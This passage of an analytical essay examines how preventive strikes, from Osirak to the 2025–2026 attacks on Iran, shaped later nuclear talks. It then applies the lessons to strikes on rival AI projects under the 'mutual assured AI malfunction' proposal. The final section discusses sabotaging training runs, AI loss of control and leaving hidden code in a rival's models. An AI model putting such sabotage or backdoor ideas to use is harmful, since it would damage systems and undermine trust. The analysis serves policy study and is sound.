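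On 19 June the Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The resolution called the strike a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the IAEA's system of inspections. It said that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. The United States held back some fighter aircraft that Israel had ordered and released them in August.

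The IAEA penalised Israel for its attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. It stopped technical assistance to Israel in September 1981, and a year later its General Conference narrowly rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States stayed away until the agency confirmed early in 1983 that Israel was still a full member. Israel had made few promises about inspection for the other members to start doubting, because it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its most important nuclear site closed to the agency.

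Egypt had more at stake because Israel still had to return the last part of the Sinai peninsula under their 1979 peace treaty. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had met President Anwar Sadat three days before the Osirak strike without mentioning it, which made Sadat look like an accomplice. Egypt condemned the attack, but on 3 August the two governments signed a protocol creating a multinational force to monitor Sinai. They had planned such a force before the strike, so it was not a reaction to Osirak. Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982. Abandoning the treaty would have put the return of Sinai at risk, so Egypt's decision to keep to it is weak evidence of what it thought of Begin.

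After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites. It also built a secret uranium enrichment programme, which inspectors discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb before the strike and pursued one with determination afterwards. Defenders of the strike reply that Saddam Hussein already wanted nuclear weapons and that losing the reactor denied him plutonium. Both accounts may be right, because an attack can set back one way of making a bomb while making a government more determined to succeed by another.

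Iraq had never trusted Israel, so the strike could not reduce its trust. But Iraq could learn from the strike that joining a treaty and passing its inspections did not protect a country from attack. The strike therefore damaged a treaty that Israel had not signed. This harmed arms control, although it was not reputational damage as defined at the start.

### Libya and North Korea's lesson

In Libya, disarmament came before the strikes. Muammar Qaddafi's government renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003, and within weeks an American aircraft flew parts of its uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Tennessee. Libya got relief from sanctions and better relations with the West, but no treaty protecting it from attack. Western aircraft began bombing Qaddafi's forces in March 2011 under Security Council Resolution 1973 and continued until October, when rebels killed him.

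On 22 March 2011, days after the first air strikes on Libya, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said through the state news agency that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming. But North Korea had already tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so the strikes cannot be what first made it want nuclear weapons.

North Korea also kept negotiating. In February 2012, four months after Qaddafi's death, it agreed to suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile tests and uranium enrichment at its Yongbyon site, and to let IAEA inspectors return, while the United States promised food aid. The agreement collapsed within weeks because North Korea announced a satellite launch. A suspension was much less risky than what Libya did, though, because North Korea could restart its centrifuges as soon as it felt threatened, while Libya had given up its centrifuges and let them be shipped to Tennessee.

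The comparison with Libya came up again in 2018, when the American national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed Libya as the model for disarming North Korea. North Korean officials replied angrily and President Trump briefly cancelled his summit with Kim Jong Un, but the two leaders met in Singapore on 12 June. Trump promised unspecified "security guarantees" and Kim committed to work towards complete denuclearization. At their next summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Trump rejected Kim's offer to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon in exchange for relief from the main UN sanctions. Under that offer, Kim would have kept his existing weapons for the time being.

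Kim's offers fit the lesson his government said it had drawn from Libya, that a state should never disarm first and trust the other side afterwards. They would also suit any nuclear-armed state that wanted sanctions lifted in return for small concessions. Libya's experience may have led North Korea to harden its terms, but North Korea remained willing to talk.

### What the American withdrawal of 2018 had already done

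Iran had reasons to distrust the United States before the strikes on its nuclear sites. Under the 2015 deal, it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted very intrusive inspections before the main sanctions were lifted in January 2016. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, but Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

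When the Biden administration tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American negotiators said they could not bind a successor. A treaty would have been harder to abandon, but it would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Iran's leaders also wanted the United States to act first by lifting sanctions, which Iran would then verify. Iran was therefore making both demands before the air strikes.

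Iran had also reduced inspections before the strikes. In February 2021 it ended the additional access it had granted under the deal, though routine inspections continued. It did so partly because of sanctions and partly because of force. Iran's parliament had ordered the change days after attackers killed the country's best-known nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in an ambush that Iran blamed on Israel. In April 2021, less than a week after talks on reviving the deal opened, an explosion damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for that too and responded by enriching uranium to 60 per cent, but it stayed in the talks, much as it would after the far larger attacks of 2025 and 2026.

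### Two attacks during negotiations

American and Iranian negotiators began a new series of talks in April 2025, with Oman as mediator, and planned a sixth round for 15 June. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared that Iran was violating its inspection obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, and a truce began two days later.

Israel called the strikes its last chance to stop an Iranian bomb. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence of Israel. The objection that matters most for later talks is that the strikes were unnecessary. Self-defence permits force only when peaceful means will not work, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after Israel attacked. Supporters of the strikes reply that Iran was using the talks to gain time. Even if that is true,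 other governments could see that negotiating with the United States had not protected Iran.

Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, made this complaint in an interview that July. "How are we going to trust the United States again?" he asked, according to Dawn's *Iran's president says country open for N-talks with Washington* (2025). He also asked how Iran could be sure that Israel would not get permission to attack again during the talks. He said Iran was nevertheless open to new talks.

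The IAEA, which had punished Israel over Osirak, gave Iran little help. In September 2025 Iran asked the agency's General Conference to prohibit attacks on nuclear sites, but withdrew the proposal after heavy American lobbying. That month Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions, and Iran abandoned an inspection arrangement it had just reached with the agency. Some of Iran's later obstruction is therefore a response to sanctions imposed by governments that had not bombed Iran.

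As Davenport (2026) pointed out in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, nuclear talks were again under way when the United States and Israel attacked Iran for the second time, on 28 February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April.

Within days, Iranian negotiators were in Islamabad for talks with a delegation under Vice President JD Vance, six weeks after the opening strikes had killed their country's Supreme Leader. The talks failed. Vance said he had left a "final and best offer". Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, said the Americans had "ultimately failed to win" Iran's trust, while media close to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, blamed excessive American demands, according to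 The New Region. These are different explanations, since a government can reject a bad offer without distrusting the side that made it, and may cite distrust only because it sounds better.

Diplomacy continued even during the fighting. On 11 June the two sides were exchanging strikes while a plane carrying Qatari mediators was stranded on the runway in Tehran. The mediators had spent the night in intensive talks there, according to the Associated Press' *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal* (2026). Pakistan's prime minister announced an agreement three days later.

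### The memorandum of June 2026

Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) reproduces its fourteen paragraphs, which show Iran's aims more precisely than speeches do.

The opening paragraph ends the fighting and commits both countries "not to initiate any war or any military operation against each other". The UN Charter already forbade them from starting a war or military operation against each other. If Iran doubted that the United States would obey the Charter, the same promise should not have reassured it much. The other paragraphs suggest that Iran did not rely on the promise alone.

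Under paragraph 13, talks on a final agreement would begin only after the parties had started to carry out certain other paragraphs, which required the United States to lift its naval blockade, allow Iranian oil sales and release frozen funds. Iran also had to act early, by arranging safe passage for merchant ships. The parties left Iran's nuclear concessions to the final agreement, except for a pledge not to build weapons and a promise to keep the programme as it was in the meantime. The two countries also agreed that Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision, whereas in 2015 it had sent most of its stock abroad.

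A binding Security Council resolution would also endorse the final agreement. That was a weak guarantee against the United States, which can veto any attempt to enforce a resolution. The Council had endorsed the 2015 deal too, and Trump left it anyway. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, called a resolution essential but said the best guarantee was the "leverage and power" Iran had discovered during the war, according to *Iran's foreign ministry says 'deep mistrust' in US remains despite deal* (2026), an AFP dispatch published by BSS. He presumably meant Iran's ability to close the strait.

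Baqaei also said that Iran's "deep mistrust" came from a long history of American wrongdoing. A spokesman might say that about any dispute, and Pezeshkian had tied his own doubts to the attack during talks. But if Baqaei was describing what Iranian officials believed, the attacks confirmed an opinion they already held.

### How the memorandum broke down

The ceasefire lasted about two weeks. The United States accused Iran of launching drones at two ships in the strait and struck back, as Davenport (2026) described in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. Negotiators still met in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. Another problem was that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the memorandum did not bind his country, although it was written to cover the allies of both the United States and Iran. This was one of the fears in Pauly's account of the assurance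 dilemma.

In July American forces launched extensive strikes after further attacks on shipping, and the US Treasury cancelled its permission for Iranian oil sales. Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to more talks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran hits back at Trump after insists truce over*, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that Iran had kept its word and that the Treasury was violating paragraph 9, which ruled out new sanctions. He could also have cited paragraph 10, which promised to permit oil exports until sanctions ended. The United States could point to Iran's promise to use its "best efforts" to keep ships safe, though Iran denied responsibility for an attack on a Qatari tanker.

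From then on, each government could base its distrust on how the other had behaved under the memorandum. It is therefore hard to tell from what Iranian officials said after July how much of their distrust came from the February attack.

The sixty days allowed for a final agreement ran out in mid-August. Pezeshkian still defended the memorandum as the best way out of the war (PBS, *Iran's president says U.S. memorandum is best path out of stalled war*, 2026). On 1 September he offered to match any American step back towards the memorandum (Tamsut, *Iran says it will return to ceasefire if US does*, 2026). Other Iranian officials took a harder line. Mohsen Rezaei, who headed Iran's top security council, soon announced seven conditions for talks. Those he made public included an end to the war on all fronts, an end to the blockade and the release of frozen funds (ANI, *Iran Sets Seven Conditions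 for Talks with US to End War*, 2026).

In early November Iran sent the United States a nuclear proposal through Qatar. A senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would discuss it only after Washington had dealt with Iran's conditions, which included sanctions and war reparations, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran holds firm on seven demands* (2026). Ali Bagheri Kani, Rezaei's deputy, wanted practical steps instead of "paper commitments". His remark concerns whether a written American promise is worth anything, so it is better evidence of doubt than the demand for reparations, which even a government that trusted the United States completely could make.

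American statements gave Iran further reason for doubt. Trump told reporters on 4 November that he would bomb Iran again "because long term, it's the only answer". Eight days later he said that the United States did not need a deal and reassigned Vance to domestic issues, just after Vance had written to Rezaei proposing direct talks (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). Araghchi welcomed the letter but saw no need for a meeting yet.

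By early December the two countries still had no agreement. They were exchanging occasional strikes, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports. "There is no trust," Araghchi said on 6 December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). He also told a Qatari channel, in an interview quoted by Iran's official news agency, that Iran had never left the negotiating table. He said the United States could either meet the seven demands or take smaller steps to build confidence, after which the two sides could discuss the demands (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)). A day earlier he had called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

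### What changed in Iran's terms

Iranian officials declared their distrust in July 2025 and in April, June, August and December 2026. Throughout this period, Iran kept sending messages, proposals or delegations. Either the declarations were partly for show, or a government can negotiate seriously with a state it does not trust. Iran's negotiating terms are more informative than these declarations. Comparing the terms over time helps to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018.

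| Subject | 2015 deal | After the 2018 withdrawal, before June 2025 | After the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee sought | Security Council endorsement | No further American withdrawal from the deal | No further war |
| Order of steps | Iran's nuclear steps before the main sanctions relief | Sanctions relief first, as part of a deal | American steps before nuclear talks begin |
| Enriched uranium | Most of it sent abroad | By 2025, a wish to keep it in Iran | Diluted, but kept in Iran |
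| Inspections | Very wide access | Extra access ended; routine inspections continued | No access to bombed sites |

The attacks most clearly changed the guarantee Iran sought. In 2021 Iran feared that a later president would restore sanctions. In November 2026 Araghchi wanted "an agreement that would ensure there was no further war", along with guarantees that Washington was serious before the talks went further (Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026)). Iran still has the earlier fear, but it now also wants protection against another American attack.

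Iran's demand that the United States act first predates the war but has grown. After 2018 Iran wanted sanctions relief at the start of a deal, and since the war it has wanted concessions before it will even discuss one. Distrust would explain this, but so would Iran's new bargaining power, since closing the strait raised oil prices around the world and gave Iran something to offer in return. Many of the concessions it wants would also reverse American actions during the war, such as the blockade.

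Iran's insistence on keeping its uranium in the country is the weakest evidence that the attacks had an effect. This was one of Araghchi's red lines in November 2026, but The Guardian had reported in April 2025, two months before the first attack, that Iran wanted to keep its stock at home as insurance against another American withdrawal. At most, the attacks hardened a position Iran already held.

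These terms help explain how a government can distrust the United States and still bargain with it. Suppose Iran gains 40 from a deal if the United States keeps it, and loses 60 if the United States takes the concessions and attacks anyway. By the formula in the first section, Iran needs to be more than 60 per cent confident of American compliance. If Iran receives 15 of the 40 in advance, its possible loss drops to 45 and the threshold falls to about 53 per cent. If it also keeps its diluted uranium at home, so that it loses only 20 when the deal fails, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent. A government that puts the chance of American compliance at 40 per cent would therefore reject the original deal but accept one with both protections.

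Each protection for Iran leaves the United States more exposed to Iranian cheating. Money paid in advance is hard to recover, and Iran can enrich diluted uranium again. If these terms raise the American loss from cheating from 20 to 60, and the deal is also worth 40 to Washington, the confidence Washington needs in Iranian compliance rises from 33 to 60 per cent. Critics in both American parties said the memorandum gave Iran too much at the start. Trump rejected Iran's terms in November. Rivals would normally deal with this problem through inspection.

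### Inspectors after the bombing

The attacks harmed inspection most. According to the Arms Control Association, IAEA inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment site at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked in June 2025. In November 2026 the agency still did not know whether the strikes had damaged the site. It had also noticed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels, where it believed Iran was storing highly enriched uranium, but could not check what the vehicles were for.

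Iran suspended cooperation after the 2025 war and has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The Arms Control Association regards this as a violation of Iran's inspection agreement, but Iran disagrees. In November 2026, it argued in a ten-page report to the IAEA that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal inspections impossible, and that it need not accept full monitoring in the meantime (Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire, *Iran Hardens Line Against Nuclear Monitoring*, 2026). A week later, its position was that inspectors could not return until the war had "permanently ended" (Nicastro, *Iran War Day 262*, 2026).

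Iran has a good reason to withhold an accurate inventory of its uranium, because an attacker could use it to learn what the bombs had missed and where to aim next. By the Downs and Jones test, withholding it is a sign of doubt. But Iran also has a self-serving reason, because secrecy about the uranium is one of its few remaining nuclear bargaining chips. That secrecy would be just as useful to a government planning to build a bomb.

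The memorandum put off the question of inspections. Vance said after the June talks that discussions on inspections would start that week, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities" before a final agreement. The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, insisted that inspections would happen and that Iran's pledge not to build weapons would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026)).

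Iran would not admit inspectors until it felt safe from the United States, which could not safely accept Iranian promises without inspectors. On 19 November the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The American complaint concerned a real obligation, but the United States had bombed the sites in question, and its president had said that month that he would do it again.

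UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British strikes of December 1998, and the Iraqi government did not let them back until November 2002. During those four years Western governments came to believe, wrongly, that Iraq had rebuilt its forbidden weapons. Without inspectors, it was much harder to discover the mistake.

### Whether other states changed their positions

If the attacks on Iran damaged American credibility more widely, other governments with weapons to bargain over should have become harder to negotiate with. North Korea is the obvious test case. It condemned the strikes of June 2025, and three months later Kim Jong Un said he would talk to the United States only if it stopped demanding that he disarm. The strikes gave him a better argument for this position, but he had already taken it in September 2022, when North Korea passed a law on its nuclear forces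 and he called the country's nuclear status irreversible and ruled out bargaining over it.

An earlier strike is more revealing because North Korea was negotiating at the time. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria that, according to American intelligence, North Korea had helped to build. Less than a month later, on 3 October, North Korea agreed with the United States and four other countries to disable its main nuclear facilities at Yongbyon by the end of the year. The strike did not stop North Korea from signing an agreement about the same technology, although it may have distinguished between Israel and the United States, and disabling a reactor can be undone.

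The states closest to the Iranian talks also kept working with Washington. Qatar and Pakistan continued to mediate after both attacks, and European governments directed their demands for nuclear access at Iran. While the war continued, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen to a dialogue with the United States on nuclear risks. For this cooperation, none of these governments had to accept an American assurance that they would not be attacked. North Korea would have to accept one if it disarmed, as would any other weaker state that gave up a weapons programme at American request.

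The lack of visible change among third states is therefore only modest evidence that they trust the United States as before. Some of the most important reactions would also be secret. The IAEA did not discover Iraq's hidden programme until a decade after Osirak. A government that concluded from Iran's experience that it should hide its work or avoid negotiations would have no reason to say so.

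## A strike on a rival's AI programme and later talks on AI limits

The best-known proposal for attacking a rival's AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect any great power to act if a rival is building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think threats of sabotage could stop states from racing towards it.

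They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their main worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs a better one. A state that reached this point a few months early might use its lead to develop weapons that defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its rivals too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to interfere before this happens. They describe measures that escalate from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities.

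The legal argument would resemble the one over Iran. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, have called threats of such sabotage "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that sabotaging its project is self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. A missile strike would probably still be preventive force, since training a model is not an attack. But a cyberattack that ruined a training run without breaking any equipment might not count as force at all, because many governments apply that term only to cyber operations with effects like those of a physical attack.

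In March 2026, in the first days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Banks and other businesses in the region lost online services. Iran said it was defending itself against countries that hosted American forces, and the Gulf governments answered that they had not attacked Iran. The strikes are a precedent for treating commercial data centres as targets in a war, but not for MAIM, because Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

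### What the proposal assumes about trust

MAIM assumes that states will not believe each other's promises about superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, explains that a state that had gained overwhelming superiority would no longer face the pressures that normally hold governments to their word. As a partial remedy, Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. But Washington may be unwilling to accept such a strict constraint.

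The proposal's supporters nevertheless expect it to lead to agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state able to sabotage its rival's projects can demand inspections in return for holding back, and that treaties without the threat of force will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They say wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and that few governments would build the means to do so without a strong reason.

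*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence by international agreement, finds this reasoning circular. A state has to threaten an attack if its rival crosses some line, but without inspections it cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it. It could threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but states have reason to resist such blackmail. MIRI adds that any openness gained this way would need "the utmost scrutiny" before anyone could trust it.

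Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. States can clarify their limits in talks or, if that fails, use an early, minor attack to signal that a rival has gone too far.

This answer works for threats, since even a vague threat makes a government cautious. But an assurance has to be more precise, or the government won't know what it must do to be safe. MIRI gives a reason to think this problem is worse for AI than for uranium. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, and developers cannot predict by how much. A government could therefore approach the limit through ordinary commercial progress and find out only when its data centre was disabled.

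Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence might slow progress but could hardly halt it permanently. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is still useful, since a state that has to protect its project against sabotage has less to spend on research. But an attack that only delays a project has a drawback for later talks, because the victim knows the attacker will be tempted to repeat it.

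Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to end China's standing as a great power. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would set American AI back by at least six months through sabotage or strikes. If that happened, he sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney notes that the same logic applies with the countries' roles reversed.

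### Why a limit on AI is not a separate subject

Downs and Jones expect a breach to damage confidence in a state's other agreements if the reasons for the breach could also make those agreements hard to keep. A government would be most tempted to break a limit on AI when it feared that its rival was about to get ahead, and the same fear would have led it to strike. The strike and the talks would also involve the same technology and the same rival. Therefore, even the theory of separate reputations predicts that the strike would damage the state's credibility in the talks, as the theory of a general reputation does.

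Both theories leave open how much the strike would damage the attacker's credibility, which depends a great deal on why it struck. A government that fears superintelligence in anybody's hands has a strong interest in a limit on everyone, including itself. Its strike might make its promise to obey a limit more believable, just as bombing a reactor might make a state's later promise not to export nuclear technology more believable. A government that struck to protect its own lead would have a strong incentive to cheat.

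Other states can get some evidence of the attacker's motive from whether it slows its own AI projects. Suppose they think it equally likely that the attacker fears the technology or is protecting its lead. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that a government afraid of the technology would slow its own work after the strike, and a 10 per cent chance that one protecting its lead would. If the attacker slows down, the probability that it fears the technology rises to about 86 per cent, and if it continues at full speed, the probability falls to about 31 per cent. Delaney similarly argues that if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably retaliate, but would be more willing to accept a slowdown that bound both countries.

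### One strike, carried out three ways

Suppose A and B are rival AI powers with nuclear weapons, and A disables B's largest training site. Two years later they negotiate a cap on the computing power either may use to train a model. B has to judge whether A will obey the cap and whether A will strike again. B also has to judge whether A would make other states observe the cap, because B gains little if a third country can ignore it.

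If A uses covert sabotage, B may not know that anyone attacked it. Suppose the cooling system fails and a fire destroys thousands of chips, and B puts the chance of such an accident in a given year at 10 per cent. If B had thought there was a 2 per cent chance of successful sabotage by A that year, it should now think there is about a 17 per cent chance that A was responsible. If it had started at 20 per cent, that figure should be about 71 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, since the risk of sabotage deters regardless. But where states expect sabotage, A can also lose B's trust over a fire it had nothing to do with.

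Keeping the sabotage secret limits the damage to A's credibility with other governments, which see only an accident and a rumour. It also lets B's leaders negotiate without appearing to reward an attacker. But proof may emerge during the talks that A attacked B and lied about it. The lie would be a reason to doubt that A would comply with the cap, because a state that cheats on a limit also has to hide what it is doing. Exposed sabotage could therefore harm A's reputation for compliance more than an open attack that did far more physical damage.

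In an open cyberattack, A admits what it did and explains why. It might say that B had let AI systems run its research without human supervision, and that it will leave B's other work alone. B may reject the explanation, but at least it knows what A claims to object to. If the site is running again within months and nobody has died, many governments will probably treat the attack as less than war. But B now knows that A can get into its networks, and that will remain a problem after the site is repaired. Delaney suggests that a saboteur could leave hidden code in a rival's models, or merely claim to have, and the victim might then hesitate to use its own systems for sensitive work.

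After a missile strike, B would know who attacked it and that the attack was a use of force. The strike may kill engineers, and B's leaders will be under heavy pressure to retaliate. This method would do most to convince B that A might strike again. B would learn less from it about whether A would secretly exceed a cap, since A did not try to hide the attack. The two governments might also be at war two years later instead of negotiating. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

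### Which belief changes, and for whom

The table shows how an attack that A has admitted might affect four observers.

| Observer | Belief that A will obey the cap | Belief that A will not strike again | Belief that A will enforce limits on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the victim | Falls, unless A slowed its own programme | Falls sharply | Rises |
| C, a third AI power | Falls somewhat | Falls, especially if C is weaker than B | Rises |
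| A's allies | Changes little | Changes little as regards themselves | Rises |
| Uninvolved states | Changes little | Changes little | Rises, but with doubts about fairness |

The strike mainly damages B's confidence that a concession would keep it safe. Iran said it lacked the same confidence after 2025. Doubts about whether A is keeping to the cap are easier to resolve, because B can check A's computing power but not its intentions.

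C's reaction could decide whether a cap is possible. If A and B limit themselves and C does not, C may overtake them both. A's strike makes it more believable that A would prevent this, which gives B a reason to sign and C a reason to join. But if A was willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival, C has little reason to think its own sites are safe. C might sign or might start building underground, depending on whether it thought that signing had protected other states.

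A's allies would mostly reason, as Germany could about the United States, that A values its promises to them more than its promises to B. But they would still worry about retaliation. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain did not bomb Iran, but Iran hit American data centres on their soil. After a strike on B, an ally that hosted A's chips might refuse to host more of them, even if it trusted A completely.

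Most other countries have no large training sites to lose. They would learn that A is willing to use force against dangerous projects, but also that A decides for itself which projects are dangerous. If A had kept training its own models, these countries could reasonably doubt that it would enforce a cap against itself or its friends. The surveys in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey suggest that people there would also judge the attack partly by who condemned it.

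### Inspection when the inspected site is a target

B might overcome its doubts about the cap by inspecting A, but A would want to inspect B as well. To show it was within the limit, B would have to declare where its chips were and which sites it used for training. A could use that declaration to choose targets for another strike, just as the United States could use an inventory of Iran's uranium.

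Suppose B sees a 40 per cent chance of another strike without an agreement. A knows about only some of B's sites, so a strike would do 50 units of damage, and B's expected loss is 20. Under the agreement, B would lose 10 in research it had to give up because of the cap, and declaring every site would raise the damage from a strike to 100. Leaving aside what B gains from A's own restraint, B should sign only if it thinks the agreement cuts the chance of a strike below 10 per cent. If inspections gave A no help with targeting, a chance below 20 per cent would be enough. The inspections, which were supposed to make trust unnecessary, therefore halve the highest strike risk B can accept.

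The problem may be smaller for AI than for uranium. Iran can hide its enriched uranium in a tunnel, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest AI data centres are so big and give off so much heat that states cannot easily put them underground. A evidently knew where B's biggest site was, since it attacked it. But A could not tell from satellite images which buildings were used for training, how they depended on one another or where B kept its spares. An inspector would learn these details, which are more useful to a saboteur than the site's location.

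After losing a large site to an attack, B would also spread its chips among smaller, better protected sites, which are harder to count. Delaney lists measures that would keep a MAIM arrangement stable, such as building data centres far from military and civilian infrastructure and not giving them the strongest protection against foreign spies. Rivals could then see more of each other's work and disrupt it with less risk of killing people. B would be very unlikely to agree to such openness after A had taken advantage of it, even though the openness was meant to make further strikes unnecessary.

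MIRI would set limits earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor than a new model's abilities. Such a cap would help B, because inspectors who count chips as they leave the factory learn less about where the chips end up. However, everyone would also have to give up some useful AI, and the cap would do little about chips that B had bought before counting began.

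### What could replace trust

Monitoring could show A whether B was complying without revealing B's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect a data centre's code and activity and report only whether the site was obeying the agreed limits. Both sides would have to trust that system, though, and after a cyberattack B would suspect any software that A had supplied. After a missile strike, B would worry more about revealing the locations of its sites. Another of their ideas is chips that report their own location. B might accept these after a cyberattack if it had learned from the attack to isolate its networks, but would find them hard to accept from a country that had just fired missiles. The chips could report to a neutral body that told A only the national total.

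Reciprocal steps would reduce how much B had to risk at once. With the figures from the Iranian example, B would gain 40 if A complied and lose 60 if A cheated, so B would need to be more than 60 per cent confident that A would comply. If they carried out the agreement in four equal stages, and a dishonest A would cheat at the first, B would risk only 15 and should begin if it is more than about 27 per cent confident that A is honest. If A instead cheated at the last stage, B would still be better off, because it would lose 15 after gaining 30.

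That result holds only if a state gains no more by cheating late than by cheating early. With superintelligence, it might gain far more by cheating late, because a state that got ahead at the final stage might never have to deal with its rival as an equal again. Stages therefore work best for limits that keep both sides well short of superintelligence, so that a violation gives a modest advantage and the other side has time to respond.

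A no-attack pledge would bar each side from striking the other's declared data centres. India and Pakistan have kept such an agreement on nuclear installations through several crises. The UN Charter already forbids these attacks, so A would be repeating a promise that many states thought it had broken. The pledge could still be useful if it settled what the Charter leaves in dispute, for instance by stating that training a model below the cap can never justify self-defence. It would also need to cover sabotage by allies and by unidentified hackers, or A could achieve the same result by other means. Any exception for emergencies would have to name who decides whether an emergency exists.

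Outside guarantees are weak against a great power, especially one with a veto in the Security Council. Other states could still help by running the inspections, holding the site lists or storing chips that each side had removed from use. They could return B's chips if A attacked, and A would then lose part of what it had gained from the cap. This would make a strike less worthwhile for A, though it would not protect B from one.

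B's best guarantee may be its own ability to retaliate. Ukraine, Libya and Iran had no comparable means of answering an attack by a nuclear power, whereas A's data centres would be as exposed as B's. Supporters of MAIM rightly argue that if both sides can disable each other's projects, B can believe that A would rather not attack first, even if B does not trust A. But this protection lasts only while the two remain evenly matched, and preserving it is one reason to want a cap.

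### Whether a strike could bring talks closer

A strike might persuade B to negotiate after years of refusing. Before the strike, B may have thought that A would never dare attack a nuclear-armed state over a computer project. Delaney observes that the United States might not take Chinese threats of this kind seriously, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Escalating gradually would show that the threat was real and leave time for negotiation before an all-out war. B might also conclude that it could no longer win the race, and prefer a limit on both sides to years of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states reluctant to cooperate could be pressed into arrangements that benefit everyone.

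This argument is strongest for the first attack. No state has openly disabled a nuclear-armed rival's AI project to prevent superintelligence, so B would learn a great deal about A's resolve from a first strike. B would learn much less from a second, because it would already know that A was willing to act, but it would have more evidence that A would not stop. Each further attack would therefore add less to the credibility of A's threats while continuing to reduce the credibility of its assurances. This favours less escalatory attacks, such as a brief and acknowledged cyberattack, over a missile strike.

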